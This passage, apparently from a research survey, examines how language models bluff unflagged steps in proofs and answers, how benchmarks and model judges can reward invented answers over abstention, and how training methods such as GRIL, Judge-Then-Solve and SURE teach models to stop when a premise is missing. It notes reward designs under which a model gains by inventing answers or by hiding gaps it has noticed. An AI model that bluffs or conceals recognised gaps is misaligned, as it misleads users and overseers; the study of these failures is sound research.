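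In a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. If readers of proofs behave similarly, an unflagged bridge can be convincing even without a word like "clearly".

Zhou and colleagues worked with models and data from 2023 and earlier. A 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives two more recent reasons for concern about model judges. WildBench, the only one of their ten benchmarks not graded right or wrong, has a model score responses from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score below a fair response that contains invented facts. Several of the others, including both mathematics benchmarks, use a model to compare answers with the key, and that model may sometimes accept a wrong bluff. These concerns come from reading how the benchmarks work, not from measuring how often judges make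 such mistakes.

Proofs may be harder to judge than trivia, because a judge who can't assess a step has to go by how it looks. A judge who sees a flag on step 2 knows the proof is incomplete, but gets no such warning if the model covers the gap with a plausible-sounding step. The flagged proof may therefore lose even if the judge has nothing against hedging.

### Honesty training and what it has achieved

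Developers train models for honesty as well as for right answers. Ravikumar acknowledges that this training has measurably improved abstention at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without any change to the main benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the preprint, says hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA and got more than three quarters of them wrong. The later GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, though its accuracy was slightly lower (Kalai et al., *Nature*). OpenAI released it anyway, so accuracy on this benchmark can't have been the deciding factor.

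In 2024, models from different developers already varied widely in how often they declined to answer, even though the developers faced the same public benchmarks. In SimpleQA results that Ravikumar rescored, GPT-4o declined 1% of questions and Claude 3 Haiku declined 75%. When he subtracted each model's wrong answers from its right ones, GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth of eight models. None of the eight scored above zero, which is what a model that always abstains would score.

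The leading models of late 2025 were still overconfident. In one part of the *Nature* experiment, the instructions set a penalty for errors equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer and gaining 1 for a right one. Without the consistency fix, all four models scored below zero with either penalty, so each would have done better by never answering. They were better at abstaining when the penalty was higher, but not enough to avoid a negative score. These results are for short factual questions and don't measure how often the same models would admit a gap in a proof.

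### Ravikumar's case for changing the benchmarks

Ravikumar argues that honesty training won't be enough unless benchmarks also reward abstention. He draws on three seemingly unrelated studies and concludes that they all point to the same missing capability, calibrated abstention. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to use tools they didn't have, even though the training involved no tools. Suleymanov and colleagues found that, when a system flagged sensitive passages, a large model rewrote them and smaller ones cut them. Bastounis and colleagues proved a theorem about systems that always answer.

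Yin's result is the most relevant to reasoning steps because it suggests that models that learn to always produce an answer on some tasks can carry that habit over to others. Suleymanov's is the least relevant because those models had to follow a rule about what to reveal, rather than deal with a gap in their knowledge.

The theorem concerns a system that reasons consistently, meaning that if it can answer a question, it also answers every reworded version correctly. If such a system always answers, it must be wrong infinitely often on certain classes of problems, including some in basic arithmetic. A consistent system can avoid these errors only by implicitly computing an "I don't know" function.

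Ravikumar doesn't claim that current language models have the consistency the theorem requires, so he doesn't apply it to them directly. He also doesn't claim that a practical method, such as abstaining below some level of confidence, would compute the function the theorem describes. The theorem therefore serves as an analogy, and the case for changing benchmarks has to rest on experiments. One of his main pieces of experimental evidence is the 24% figure from AbstentionBench, which he notes comes from two pairs of models.

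Shi and colleagues restored much of the lost abstention by changing the training problems and their rewards, without first changing any leaderboard, so the experiments don't establish that benchmark reform is necessary. The weaker claim that reform might matter in practice is more convincing, since reform would make developers more willing to use such methods.

Ravikumar conjectures that honesty training helps when a model recognises its uncertainty but not when it wrongly believes that it knows the answer. Many bridges could come from such mistaken beliefs. Rescoring a benchmark wouldn't directly help a model that is 95% sure of a false step, because the model would still assert the step under most scoring rules. Training with a penalty for errors might help, because the penalty applies to a wrong answer however sure the model was.

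He says he would change his mind, and treat benchmark reform as helpful but not necessary, if honesty training alone brought errors below 10% on an abstention benchmark made of questions that nobody could answer with the information and tools provided. He admits this is only a proxy, because his conjecture is about what a particular model doesn't know, and benchmarks for that remain an open problem. It would be a weak proxy for flagging underivable steps, because a model could pass by learning to notice missing information and still assert every true step it could not prove without flagging the gap.

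## Whether a model can detect a step it cannot derive

If Ravikumar is right that honesty training helps only when a model recognises its uncertainty, the benefit of that training depends on how often the model does so. To flag a step, a model needs a signal that distinguishes it from the sound steps around it. Researchers have looked for this signal in the confidence a model states while writing, in its judgement when it rereads the trace, and in its token probabilities and activations (the internal numbers from which it computes each token). They have mostly tested for wrong steps and wrong answers, which an answer key or a judge can identify. A true step that the model can't derive, such as 2p > n in the factorial proof, would count as sound in these tests.

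### Confidence stated while writing

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) solve mathematics problems. After every step, the model wrote one percentage for its confidence in that step alone and a second for its confidence that everything so far was correct. The models wrote 15,200 traces, eight for each problem they attempted.

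Theron kept the problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, which left 3,873 usable traces. Claude Opus 5.5 read each trace alongside a reference solution, with the percentages removed, and looked for the first wrong step. It found a wrong step in 2,017 of the traces. On a separate set of 200 human-labeled traces, it identified the exact step where the error first occurred in 85 of 100 faulty traces and found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones.

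At the first error, Qwen had the lowest average confidence in the step, at 95.3%, and Phi-4 the highest, at 99.9%. Llama averaged 97.6% and Mistral 99.3%. Confidence in the trace so far was almost the same, at 95.1% to 99.9%, and in traces without errors it averaged 95.5% to 100%. Llama's confidence in the trace fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. The other three models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of errors.

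Even if a model's confidence is always high, it could still help identify errors. If confidence were 96% at the model's errors and 99% everywhere else, a program could flag every step below 98%. The usual measure of such separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad step has lower confidence than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

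Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as bad. Bad steps therefore tended to come late, and a rule based only on the step number would have scored about 0.7. To remove this effect, Theron compared only steps with the same number. Confidence in the trace so far then scored 0.537 for Qwen, 0.561 for Llama, 0.525 for Mistral and 0.500 for Phi-4, all at or near chance.

The models also failed to account for how small doubts accumulate across steps. If a model is 95% sure of each of five steps, given the steps before it, its confidence in all five should be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. But the models nearly always gave the same percentage for the whole chain as for a single step.

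### Adding doubt from outside

A model might fail to flag errors because its confidence stays high, or because low confidence has no effect on what it writes next. To distinguish these explanations, Theron cut traces off just after the first error, set both percentages to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same with sound traces, cut at similar points, to measure how much a false alarm would reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

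| Model | After an error, 95% tag → 10% tag | After a sound step, 95% tag → 10% tag |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

The low tag raised correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points, even though it did not identify the error. In a second version, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its steps whenever its confidence in the trace fell below 50%. With this instruction, Phi-4 recovered from 38.5% of errors, but the models also acted on the low tag when the steps were sound. Llama reconsidered its work in 91.7% of the continuations after sound steps, and the tag cut its success rate there from 76.2% to 53.4%.

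Whether such tags help overall therefore depends on how often they land on real errors. If a share π of the tagged steps are wrong, the expected change in accuracy is

π × (gain on wrong steps) − (1 − π) × (loss on sound steps),

which is positive when π exceeds loss / (gain + loss). For Llama without the extra instruction this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. False alarms also accumulate over a trace. A detector that wrongly tags 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm in the five steps before an error at step 6.

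A wrong flag should do less damage if it is meant only for the reader, since the model has no instruction to start again. But the flag still becomes part of the model's input, so needless flags could disrupt later steps.

Theron tested ordinary instruction-tuned models, and the results may not carry over to reasoning models, which learn to backtrack through reinforcement learning. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to the middle levels of a competition benchmark. Using a model as judge adds some noise, but confidence was equally flat one step either side of the located error, so small mistakes in location can't explain the result. A bigger limitation for flagging is that the study included only problems the model sometimes solved. Many of the errors were probably slips, and a model may be less confident at a step it cannot derive. Theron also didn't have the models reread their traces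 or compare their percentages with their token probabilities, so it remains unclear whether the models had information about their errors that the percentages didn't reflect.

### Rereading a finished trace

Mei and colleagues, who found reasoning models overconfident in wrong answers, also gave a model the earlier trace and answer, asked it to look for flaws, and had it state its confidence again. This second pass improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More reasoning in the first pass made the models more confident in their wrong answers. These results are for confidence in whole answers, not individual steps, and for models from early 2025.

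Rereading looks more promising when a model has to locate an error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prompted eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters to write one self-contained thought at a time. When the final answer was wrong, they numbered the thoughts and asked the same model to identify the first bad one. They then discarded that thought and everything after it, and had the model continue from the remaining text, which they called a clean prefix if it contained no error.

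The text before the point a model flagged was free of errors in 60–80% of cases when the model had written in separate thoughts, compared with 30–45% when it had written continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage. The larger models' choices clustered around the true location of the error, so they weren't simply flagging early thoughts, though a model that always flagged its first thought would score 100% on this measure. The smaller models more often flagged a thought after the error. Continuing from an error-free prefix led to a right answer two to four times as often as continuing from one that still contained an error.

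Three other models judged the "true" location, and all three agreed on only 51% of the traces written as separate thoughts. They agreed less well on where errors began in continuous text, so some of the difference between the two formats may come from less reliable reference locations. Clear step boundaries still seem likely to help, and they would be easy to include in any format for flags.

These tests used an answer key to establish beforehand that something was wrong. Samanta and colleagues also removed the key and had the models judge their own answers. The models caught 68.3% of wrong answers but also rejected about a third of the right ones. When they then located and rewrote the supposed errors, they spoiled 10.9% of the right answers and fixed 6.2% of the wrong ones. When they changed an answer only after rejecting it in all nine judgements, they still spoiled 6.0% and fixed 3.5%.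 The system achieved a net gain only after the researchers made it return to its first answer whenever the model couldn't find the error it had reported or ran out of attempts.

Models therefore seem better at finding an error they know exists than at deciding whether there is one. A model writing a proof has to decide whether each step contains an error, usually without an answer key.

When a key is available during training, the first ability can be useful by itself. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had a model name the first bad step in a failed attempt, sampled new continuations from just before it, and applied the reward only to the new text. This produced better models than standard GRPO on most of the benchmarks they tried. In an audit on coding problems, about half of the model's choices fell at or before the point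 of failure that Claude Opus 4.5 identified. At least one of four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of these choices and 16.3% of the others. The method teaches a model to replace a bad step, so it gives no direct practice in marking one.

### Token probabilities and activations

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a measure of its uncertainty is available without asking for one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, scored each step by the average log-probability of its tokens:

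c_j = (1 / number of tokens in step j) × Σ log P(token | everything before it).

They collected 8,000 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared this score with that of a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge steps. The two rankings agreed with an nDCG of 0.9022. nDCG measures ranking quality, giving most weight to the top of the list, and equals 1 for the ideal order.

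This figure is less impressive than it looks because nDCG stays high when most items have similar target scores. Suppose the reward model gives nine steps of a ten-step trace a score of 0.9 and the remaining step 0.1. The worst possible ranking, which puts the low-scoring step first, still has an nDCG of about 0.85. The comparison also involves only one small model and measures agreement with another model's judgement, not whether each step is correct.

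Wang and colleagues found better evidence by using the score in training. They did not reward the least probable steps of correct solutions or penalize the most probable steps of failed ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 54.54%, compared with 53.37% when they chose the steps at random, so the score probably contains some information about quality. But they give "self-doubt detours" as an example of the low-probability text that should earn no credit. An honest flag could easily fall into that category, and using the score this way would then make flags less likely to survive training.

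Mavi, Jaroria and Sun come closest to comparing all these signals on one task. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to solve GSM8K problems with a calculator, and tried several ways of scoring its solutions step by step:

| Source of the step scores | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model as it worked | 0.546 |
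| The original Llama model, prompted to judge each step | 0.676 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.750 |
| Copy of Llama fine-tuned to score steps | 0.907 |

The model's stated confidence was close to chance, as it was for Theron. A scorer trained on the model's activations did better, and a model trained specifically to judge steps did better still. Both scorers learned from labels that GPT-5 produced by comparing each step with a reference solution.

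The order of results varied by signal. A measure based on token probabilities scored 0.395 on these problems, worse than guessing, but 0.849 on a conversational question-answering task. Mavi and colleagues suspect that the calculator's output distorted the probabilities. A developer who wanted to turn token probabilities into flags would need to test them on each kind of task.

In 60 of 879 test solutions, the model reached the right answer through at least one faulty step. Step-by-step scoring with the fine-tuned copy detected 60% of these solutions, the activation classifier detected about 27%, and the model's stated confidence detected none.

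Token uncertainty can also help predict failure before a trace ends. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, summarised how uncertainty changes over a trace and trained a classifier on these summaries to predict whether the final answer would be right. On GSM8K its AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807 for five small models, and the best result using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801. Uncertainty fell more steeply in traces that ended in right answers. On a set of logic puzzles, however, the AUROC was only 0.519 and 0.550 for two of the five models. Because the classifier predicts whether the final answer is right, a model could use it to decide when to slow down or abstain, but not which step to flag.

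### Errors made with confidence

All of these signals depend on a wrong step looking different from a right one. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which traces go wrong. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early and continues with little further doubt. With persistent uncertainty, it never settles on a path, and signs of trouble build up until the end.

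To test this, they trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from the token probabilities in either the first part of each trace or the whole trace. If the model committed early, the later tokens should add mostly noise, so the first part alone should predict failure better than the whole trace. Of 23 combinations of model and data set, they classed 14 as committed and 9 as persistent.

The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is fairly weak. The early part beat the whole trace in all 14 committed cases, but the researchers used that result to class them as committed. They also picked the best of up to six starting portions, so a small advantage was likely to appear by chance. The pooled advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each case is a combination of a model and a data set, so the classes don't show whether any particular trace was committed.

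The concern doesn't depend on that classification, and it also applies to agreement among sampled answers. In tests by Thoria and colleagues on graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 samples predicted failure much better than token probabilities from a single trace did. But if a model strongly favors a false claim, all 15 samples can contain the same error, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

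The factorial example included the false claim that the largest prime p ≤ n always satisfies p > n − 10. A model that had learned this claim as fact would give the sentence a high probability and report high confidence in it. Fresh samples would repeat the claim, and the model would probably approve it on rereading, because it would be checking the claim against the same learned error. To detect the error, the model would have to attempt a proof and recognize that it fails, or run a program that reaches the counterexample at n = 123.

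### Revealing a signal or creating one

Whether training can draw on a signal depends partly on what it costs to obtain:

| Signal | Extra reading or sampling | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated while writing (Theron) | No | No |
| Model names its first error (Samanta and colleagues) | One more pass | Answer key, to establish that an error exists |
| Average log-probability of a step (Wang and colleagues) | No | No |
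| Classifier on token probabilities (Thoria and colleagues) | No | Right and wrong final answers |
| Classifier on activations (Mavi and colleagues) | No | Right and wrong steps |
| Fine-tuned step scorer (Mavi and colleagues) | One more pass | Right and wrong steps |
| Agreement among samples (Thoria and colleagues) | Several new traces | No |

If a model's activations already separate good steps from bad ones, training only has to connect that information to what the model writes, and rewarding accurate stated confidence is a natural way to do so. The gap between 0.546 for stated confidence and 0.750 for activations suggests that, at least in arithmetic, activations contain information that stated confidence leaves out. Missing premises may also be a favourable case, since models often detect them early and then continue anyway. However, a classifier trained on activations may pick up on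 which steps tend to be hard, rather than on information about the model's own derivation. Flags based on difficulty would still be useful, but they might not transfer to a different kind of problem.

If training only teaches a model to report a signal it already has, the reports can't be more accurate than the signal, so this won't help much when the model is confident in a wrong step. For those errors, training has to teach the model to recognise faults it currently misses. The fine-tuned scorer's 0.907 shows that training on step labels can do this for school mathematics, where GPT-5 and a reference solution can supply the labels. Labelling research-level proofs would require someone or something to find the faults first.

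Labels that mark only whether a step is correct would also leave "clearly 2p > n" unflagged for a model that has no proof of it. Asking the model for a derivation and checking it, as learner-relative labels for imitation would require, would flag both that step and the false claim about gaps between primes, however sure the model is. But this needs a checker that rejects plausible but invented derivations, which is much harder to get for difficult mathematics than a confidence score.

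## Training models to stop when a premise is missing

Deleting a premise from a solvable problem avoids the need for such a checker. Suppose a problem says that an integer leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 15, and asks for the sum of its remainders on division by 3 and by 5. Those remainders are 1 and 2, so the answer is 3. Without the sentence about 15, the problem can't be solved, and whoever deleted it knows what is missing. A program can therefore label thousands of problems this way, with the model expected to answer the intact version and to ask for the missing premise or abstain on the damaged one. The labels are correct for any model trained on them, which is probably why training methods for missing premises are more developed than those for other underivable steps.

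### Asking for the missing sentence

The remainder problem comes from Qiu and colleagues, who call their training method GRIL (Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning). Their program deletes a sentence from a problem, has a language model confirm that the rest is unsolvable, and keeps the deleted sentence for use in training. Half of the training problems are left intact, so always asking for missing information is a poor strategy.

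In each turn the model either answers or asks for clarification by writing "insufficient information". If it asks about a damaged problem, it receives the deleted sentence and tries to solve the completed problem. If it answers a damaged problem, it learns only that the answer is incorrect and can try again, up to a limit of four turns. If it asks about an intact problem, it receives a penalty and a message that nothing is missing. Because the program always supplies the right premise, the model doesn't have to name the one it needs, and the reward doesn't test whether it has located the gap.

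For a damaged problem, the total reward is

R = 0.3 × r_base × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × r_correct × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0),

where n is the number of turns the model used before asking. For an intact problem, a right answer earns r_correct and a needless request costs 2. Qiu and colleagues don't give values for r_base and r_correct, but their sample logs show a reward of 1 for an immediate request. With both set to 1, the rewards for a damaged problem are:

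| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks at once, then solves the problem | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 |
| Gives two invented answers, then asks and solves the problem | 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.775 |
| Asks at once, then fails to solve the problem | 0.3 |
| Never asks | 0 |

The penalty for asking two turns late is only 0.225, compared with 2 for a needless request. A model that is unsure whether a premise is missing can ask at once, or it can guess first and ask only if the guess turns out to be wrong. Asking at once gains 0.15 if a premise is missing and loses 2 if none is, so it is the better choice only when the model is at least 93% sure that one is missing. The high penalty for needless requests discourages constant questions, but it also means a model with moderate doubts does better by inventing an answer first.

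### How GRIL compares with prompting and imitation

Qiu and colleagues compared GRIL with the untrained model, a prompt warning that information might be missing, and training the model to imitate dialogues written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows results on 865 damaged GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the percentage of gaps the model detected, then the percentage of problems it went on to solve.

| Model | Untrained | Prompted | Imitation | GRIL |
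|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 / 1.8 | 45.7 / 21.0 | 64.6 / 31.6 | 90.8 / 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 / 20.6 | 81.5 / 54.9 | 90.3 / 62.7 | 88.0 / 73.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2 / 16.0 | 79.2 / 44.6 | 82.4 / 48.4 | 84.6 / 52.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 / 41.3 | 88.9 / 66.7 | 92.8 / 63.6 | 96.5 / 72.8 |

The warning alone brought detection to about 80% or more in three of the four models, so these models could already find many of the gaps. The 3-billion-parameter model detected more gaps when trained by imitation than with GRIL (90.3% versus 88.0%), as did Qwen3-0.6B on a second set of damaged problems (81.8% versus 79.2%). These results fit the earlier argument about imitation. The writer of the training dialogue lacks the deleted premise just as the learner does, so copying the writer's admission teaches the learner something true.

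GRIL still solved more problems in both of those cases. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio of problems solved to gaps detected was about 84% with GRIL and 69% with imitation. Some of this advantage arose because reinforcement learning also made the models better at ordinary mathematics. On intact GSM8K problems, the smallest Qwen2.5 model improved from 52.0% to 69.7% and the 3-billion-parameter model from 77.1% to 83.7%. Detection is therefore the better measure of whether a model has learned to stop, and GRIL's lead over imitation in detection is small except in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

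The gain may also look larger than it is because that model started at 4.6%. In a separate test that mixed damaged and intact problems, the same untrained model detected 41.9% of the gaps. GRIL raised this to 86.1%, and 96.1% of the trained model's requests were justified.

### Early doubt and late stopping

Qiu and colleagues also measured how much a model writes after it first expresses doubt. In preliminary tests, more than 47% of the tokens came after that point, although the models identified fewer than 41% of the damaged problems as incomplete. In one sample trace, the problem describes a person who baked 55 cookies but omits the number of jars. By its third sentence, the model has noted that it has no information about the jars. It then tries five jars with 11 cookies each, withdraws the assumption, suggests that the question may be a test, and repeats the same doubt several times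 before concluding that information is missing.

GRIL reduced the share of text after the first doubt from 63% to 27% on SVAMP, a set of school word problems. On Formula, another set, detection of missing premises rose from 30% to 99%, but the share fell only from 43% to 40%.

The reward partly explains this, because it decays with the number of turns, not tokens. A model that expresses doubt in its third sentence, speculates for another twenty and then asks still gets the full detection reward. The decay still seems to shorten responses indirectly. When Qiu and colleagues removed it, the average length rose from 472 to 838 tokens and detection fell from 93.6% to 89.4%, while the share of problems solved rose from 61.7% to 65.9%.

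### Broken chains of deduction

GRIL relies on a language model to confirm that a damaged problem is unsolvable. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating problems from graphs, so that a program can determine whether a derivation exists. In its GraphLA data set, each node of the graph is the price of a dish and each edge is an equation linking two prices. For example, if a crab cake costs 17 dollars and two burritos cost 12 dollars less than two crab cakes, a burrito costs 11 dollars. Each test problem has 15 prices and requires a chain of 5 to 14 equations, with irrelevant equations mixed in. In half of the problems, the program removes one equation from the chain, which makes "Unknown" the right answer.

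A companion set, GraphLI, uses rules of logic instead of prices. The model has to determine whether a conclusion follows from a list of statements about students, such as "if Clara celebrated a birthday, then David prepared slides". In about half of the problems, the program breaks the chain of statements by removing a premise, altering one, or altering the conclusion.

Liu and colleagues trained three small models with several methods. The table gives percent accuracy on GraphLA, first for intact problems and then for broken ones.

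| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 7.7 / 99.7 | 4.0 / 31.6 | 33.3 / 99.7 |
| GRPO | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| GRPO on easier problems first | 99.0 / 89.2 | 0 / 100 | 94.9 / 99.3 |
| GRPO with a correct trace added (ANCHOR) | 39.4 / 91.9 | 22.9 / 98.3 | 99.3 / 99.3 |
| ANCHOR on easier problems first | 97.6 / 99.7 | 29.3 / 96.6 | 98.7 / 99.7 |

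With plain GRPO, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" to everything, whereas outcome rewards usually encourage guessing. The starting accuracies suggest why. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 0.7% of intact problems and 18.9% of broken ones correctly. If every problem of a given kind were equally hard, all five sampled responses would be wrong on about 97% of intact problems, and a group with no correct responses provides no training signal about correctness. On broken problems, about 65% of groups would contain at least one correct "Unknown". Nearly all of the useful signal would therefore favour "Unknown", and the model would become less and less likely to attempt a calculation.

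ANCHOR, the method Liu and colleagues propose, adds one correct trace to the five that the model writes. If all five of the model's responses earn 0 and the added trace earns 1, the mean reward is 1/6 and the standard deviation is 0.373. The added trace then has an advantage of +2.24 and each failed response has −0.45. Liu and colleagues prove that the added trace contributes a term like the one in imitation, multiplied by its advantage. If m of the model's five responses are right, and correctness alone determines the reward, that advantage is

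√((5 − m) / (m + 1)).

The imitation weight falls from 2.24 when the model always fails to 1 when it succeeds twice, and to 0 when it always succeeds, so the model imitates most strongly on problems it cannot yet solve. The added traces come from a program that searches the whole graph and writes out every step. Imitating expert proofs this strongly would be risky because they can skip steps with words like "clearly".

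ANCHOR prevented the collapse in all three models, though only the 1.7-billion-parameter model became accurate on both kinds of problem without further help. Starting with easier problems worked better than ANCHOR in four of the six combinations of model and data set, including all three on GraphLI, but it was less dependable. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of prices in the easier GraphLA problems from 5 to 8, the 3-billion-parameter model failed completely, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster.

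The plain GRPO results show why a high abstention rate on broken problems means little by itself. A model that can't follow a chain of 14 equations also can't tell whether one is missing, so its "Unknown" gives no information about the problem. After the collapse, "Unknown" on an intact problem would accurately reflect that the model can't solve it, but the scoring counts that answer as an error.

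### When a model notices the gap and answers anyway

Larger reasoning models often recognise that information is missing but answer anyway, while small models may not recognise it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition and abstention separately. A language model judged whether the model had recognised in each response that information was missing, and a classifier judged whether the final answer was an abstention. Without extra training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised the problem in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. Both models still answered in about 60% of the cases where they recognised the problem.

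The Judge-Then-Solve method makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether anything is missing, and writes either ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. After UNANSWERABLE, it must end its reasoning immediately and abstain. In one sample question, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself, and the model is asked how many slices are left. The trained model responds that the total number of slices is missing, so the two slices can't be compared with the fractions. This response is more useful than GRIL's fixed phrase because it tells the user what information to supply.

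Gu and colleagues first trained the models to imitate 1,091 traces in this format, written mostly by GPT-5.2, and then applied GRPO. A response earns 1 point for following the format and 1 if its final behaviour matches its judgement. If it meets both conditions, it earns another point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, and loses 1 for abstaining on an answerable question. A term of at most 0.1 favours shorter responses among those that should have abstained but didn't, and longer ones among failed attempts at answerable questions.

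The table gives the percentage of responses that noticed missing information, followed by the percentage that abstained.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3 → 18.6 | 52.9 → 21.1 |
| Prompted to check for missing information | 56.5 → 52.7 | 72.8 → 65.8 |
| GRPO without the judging format | 64.7 → 52.7 | 69.4 → 63.6 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 → 88.5 | 72.9 → 72.4 |

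Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated cases in which a model noticed a missing premise but kept reasoning, partly because its format requires a verdict at the start and allows no further reasoning after UNANSWERABLE. The average response to questions with missing premises fell from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. It is less clear whether the method helps models notice missing premises. The DeepSeek model noticed many more with it, but the Qwen model noticed almost exactly as many with a prompt to look for them as with the method.

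The training also caused some unnecessary abstention. The DeepSeek model answered 92.4% of answerable questions, down from 100%, and its share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. The Qwen model's share of correct answers fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. This tradeoff is reasonable for medical questions, one of the uses Gu and colleagues have in mind, but less attractive for a model that mostly receives well-posed problems.

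### Penalising reasoning after the gap

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) penalised what the model writes after it notices a gap, wherever in the trace that happens. They found that reasoning models usually identify missing information within the first quarter of the trace. Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. In an exploratory study, people spent about the same time on both kinds.

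Their reward, called SURE, is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A right response is a correct answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero. Suppose a model notes the gap in sentence 10 and eventually abstains. It earns 0.625 if the trace runs to 40 sentences and 0.92 if it ends after 12.

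The same formula can give a wrong answer a higher reward when the model doesn't mention the gap. A model that notes the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then invents an answer earns 0.125. If it invents the answer without mentioning the gap, it earns 0.5. This could teach a model not to mention gaps it detects. Tsvilodub and colleagues recognised a related loophole, in which the model delays the first mention. The first mention stayed at about the same position in the 4-billion-parameter models and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter one. Abstention also increased, so widespread concealment seems unlikely.

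SURE raised the rate of correct abstention by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points on average and cut the length of traces by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 for a reward that penalised length directly. But the improvement in abstention doesn't depend on the new term. On the AbstentionBench questions that were neither subjective nor based on a false premise, the untrained 4-billion-parameter models abstained correctly 69% of the time. SURE raised this to 77%, while rewarding only correct responses raised it to 85%. But SURE kept accuracy on the corresponding answerable questions at 72%, compared with 69% for the simpler reward, and produced much shorter traces.

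In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE with the method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, which uses a model's activations to predict whether a question is unanswerable and, if so, interrupts the model. SURE abstained correctly slightly more often (83.4% vs. 79.2%). It also abstained on far fewer answerable questions (18.4% vs. 33.3%), though 18.4% would still be high for everyday use.

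Judge-Then-Solve has the stronger results on cases where a model identifies a gap but answers anyway. However, it checks only once, at the start, which suits gaps visible in the question. SURE is closer to what a proof requires, because a model may reach a step halfway through that it can't derive. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave a direct comparison to future work.

### Steps that are derivable but too hard

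The factorial problem has no missing premise. A model that checks the question before starting should correctly conclude that it is answerable, and would meet the difficulty only when it reaches 2p > n. Under these rewards, abstaining on such a problem counts as a mistake. The table shows the reward a model receives on a solvable problem that it cannot solve. It omits Judge-Then-Solve's small length term.

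| Method | Wrong answer | Claim that information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL | 0 | −2 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 2 | 1 |
| SURE | 0.5 | 0.5 or less |

GRIL and Judge-Then-Solve both reward a wrong answer more than an abstention here, and SURE rewards it at least as much. Without these penalties, a model could abstain on everything. A model that has forgotten a theorem would also be wrong to say that information is missing. But a model earns no credit for saying "I cannot prove this", as with Shi and colleagues' reward for refusing unanswerable problems. In SURE, the language model that locates k is instructed not to count expressions of being stuck as noticing missing information.

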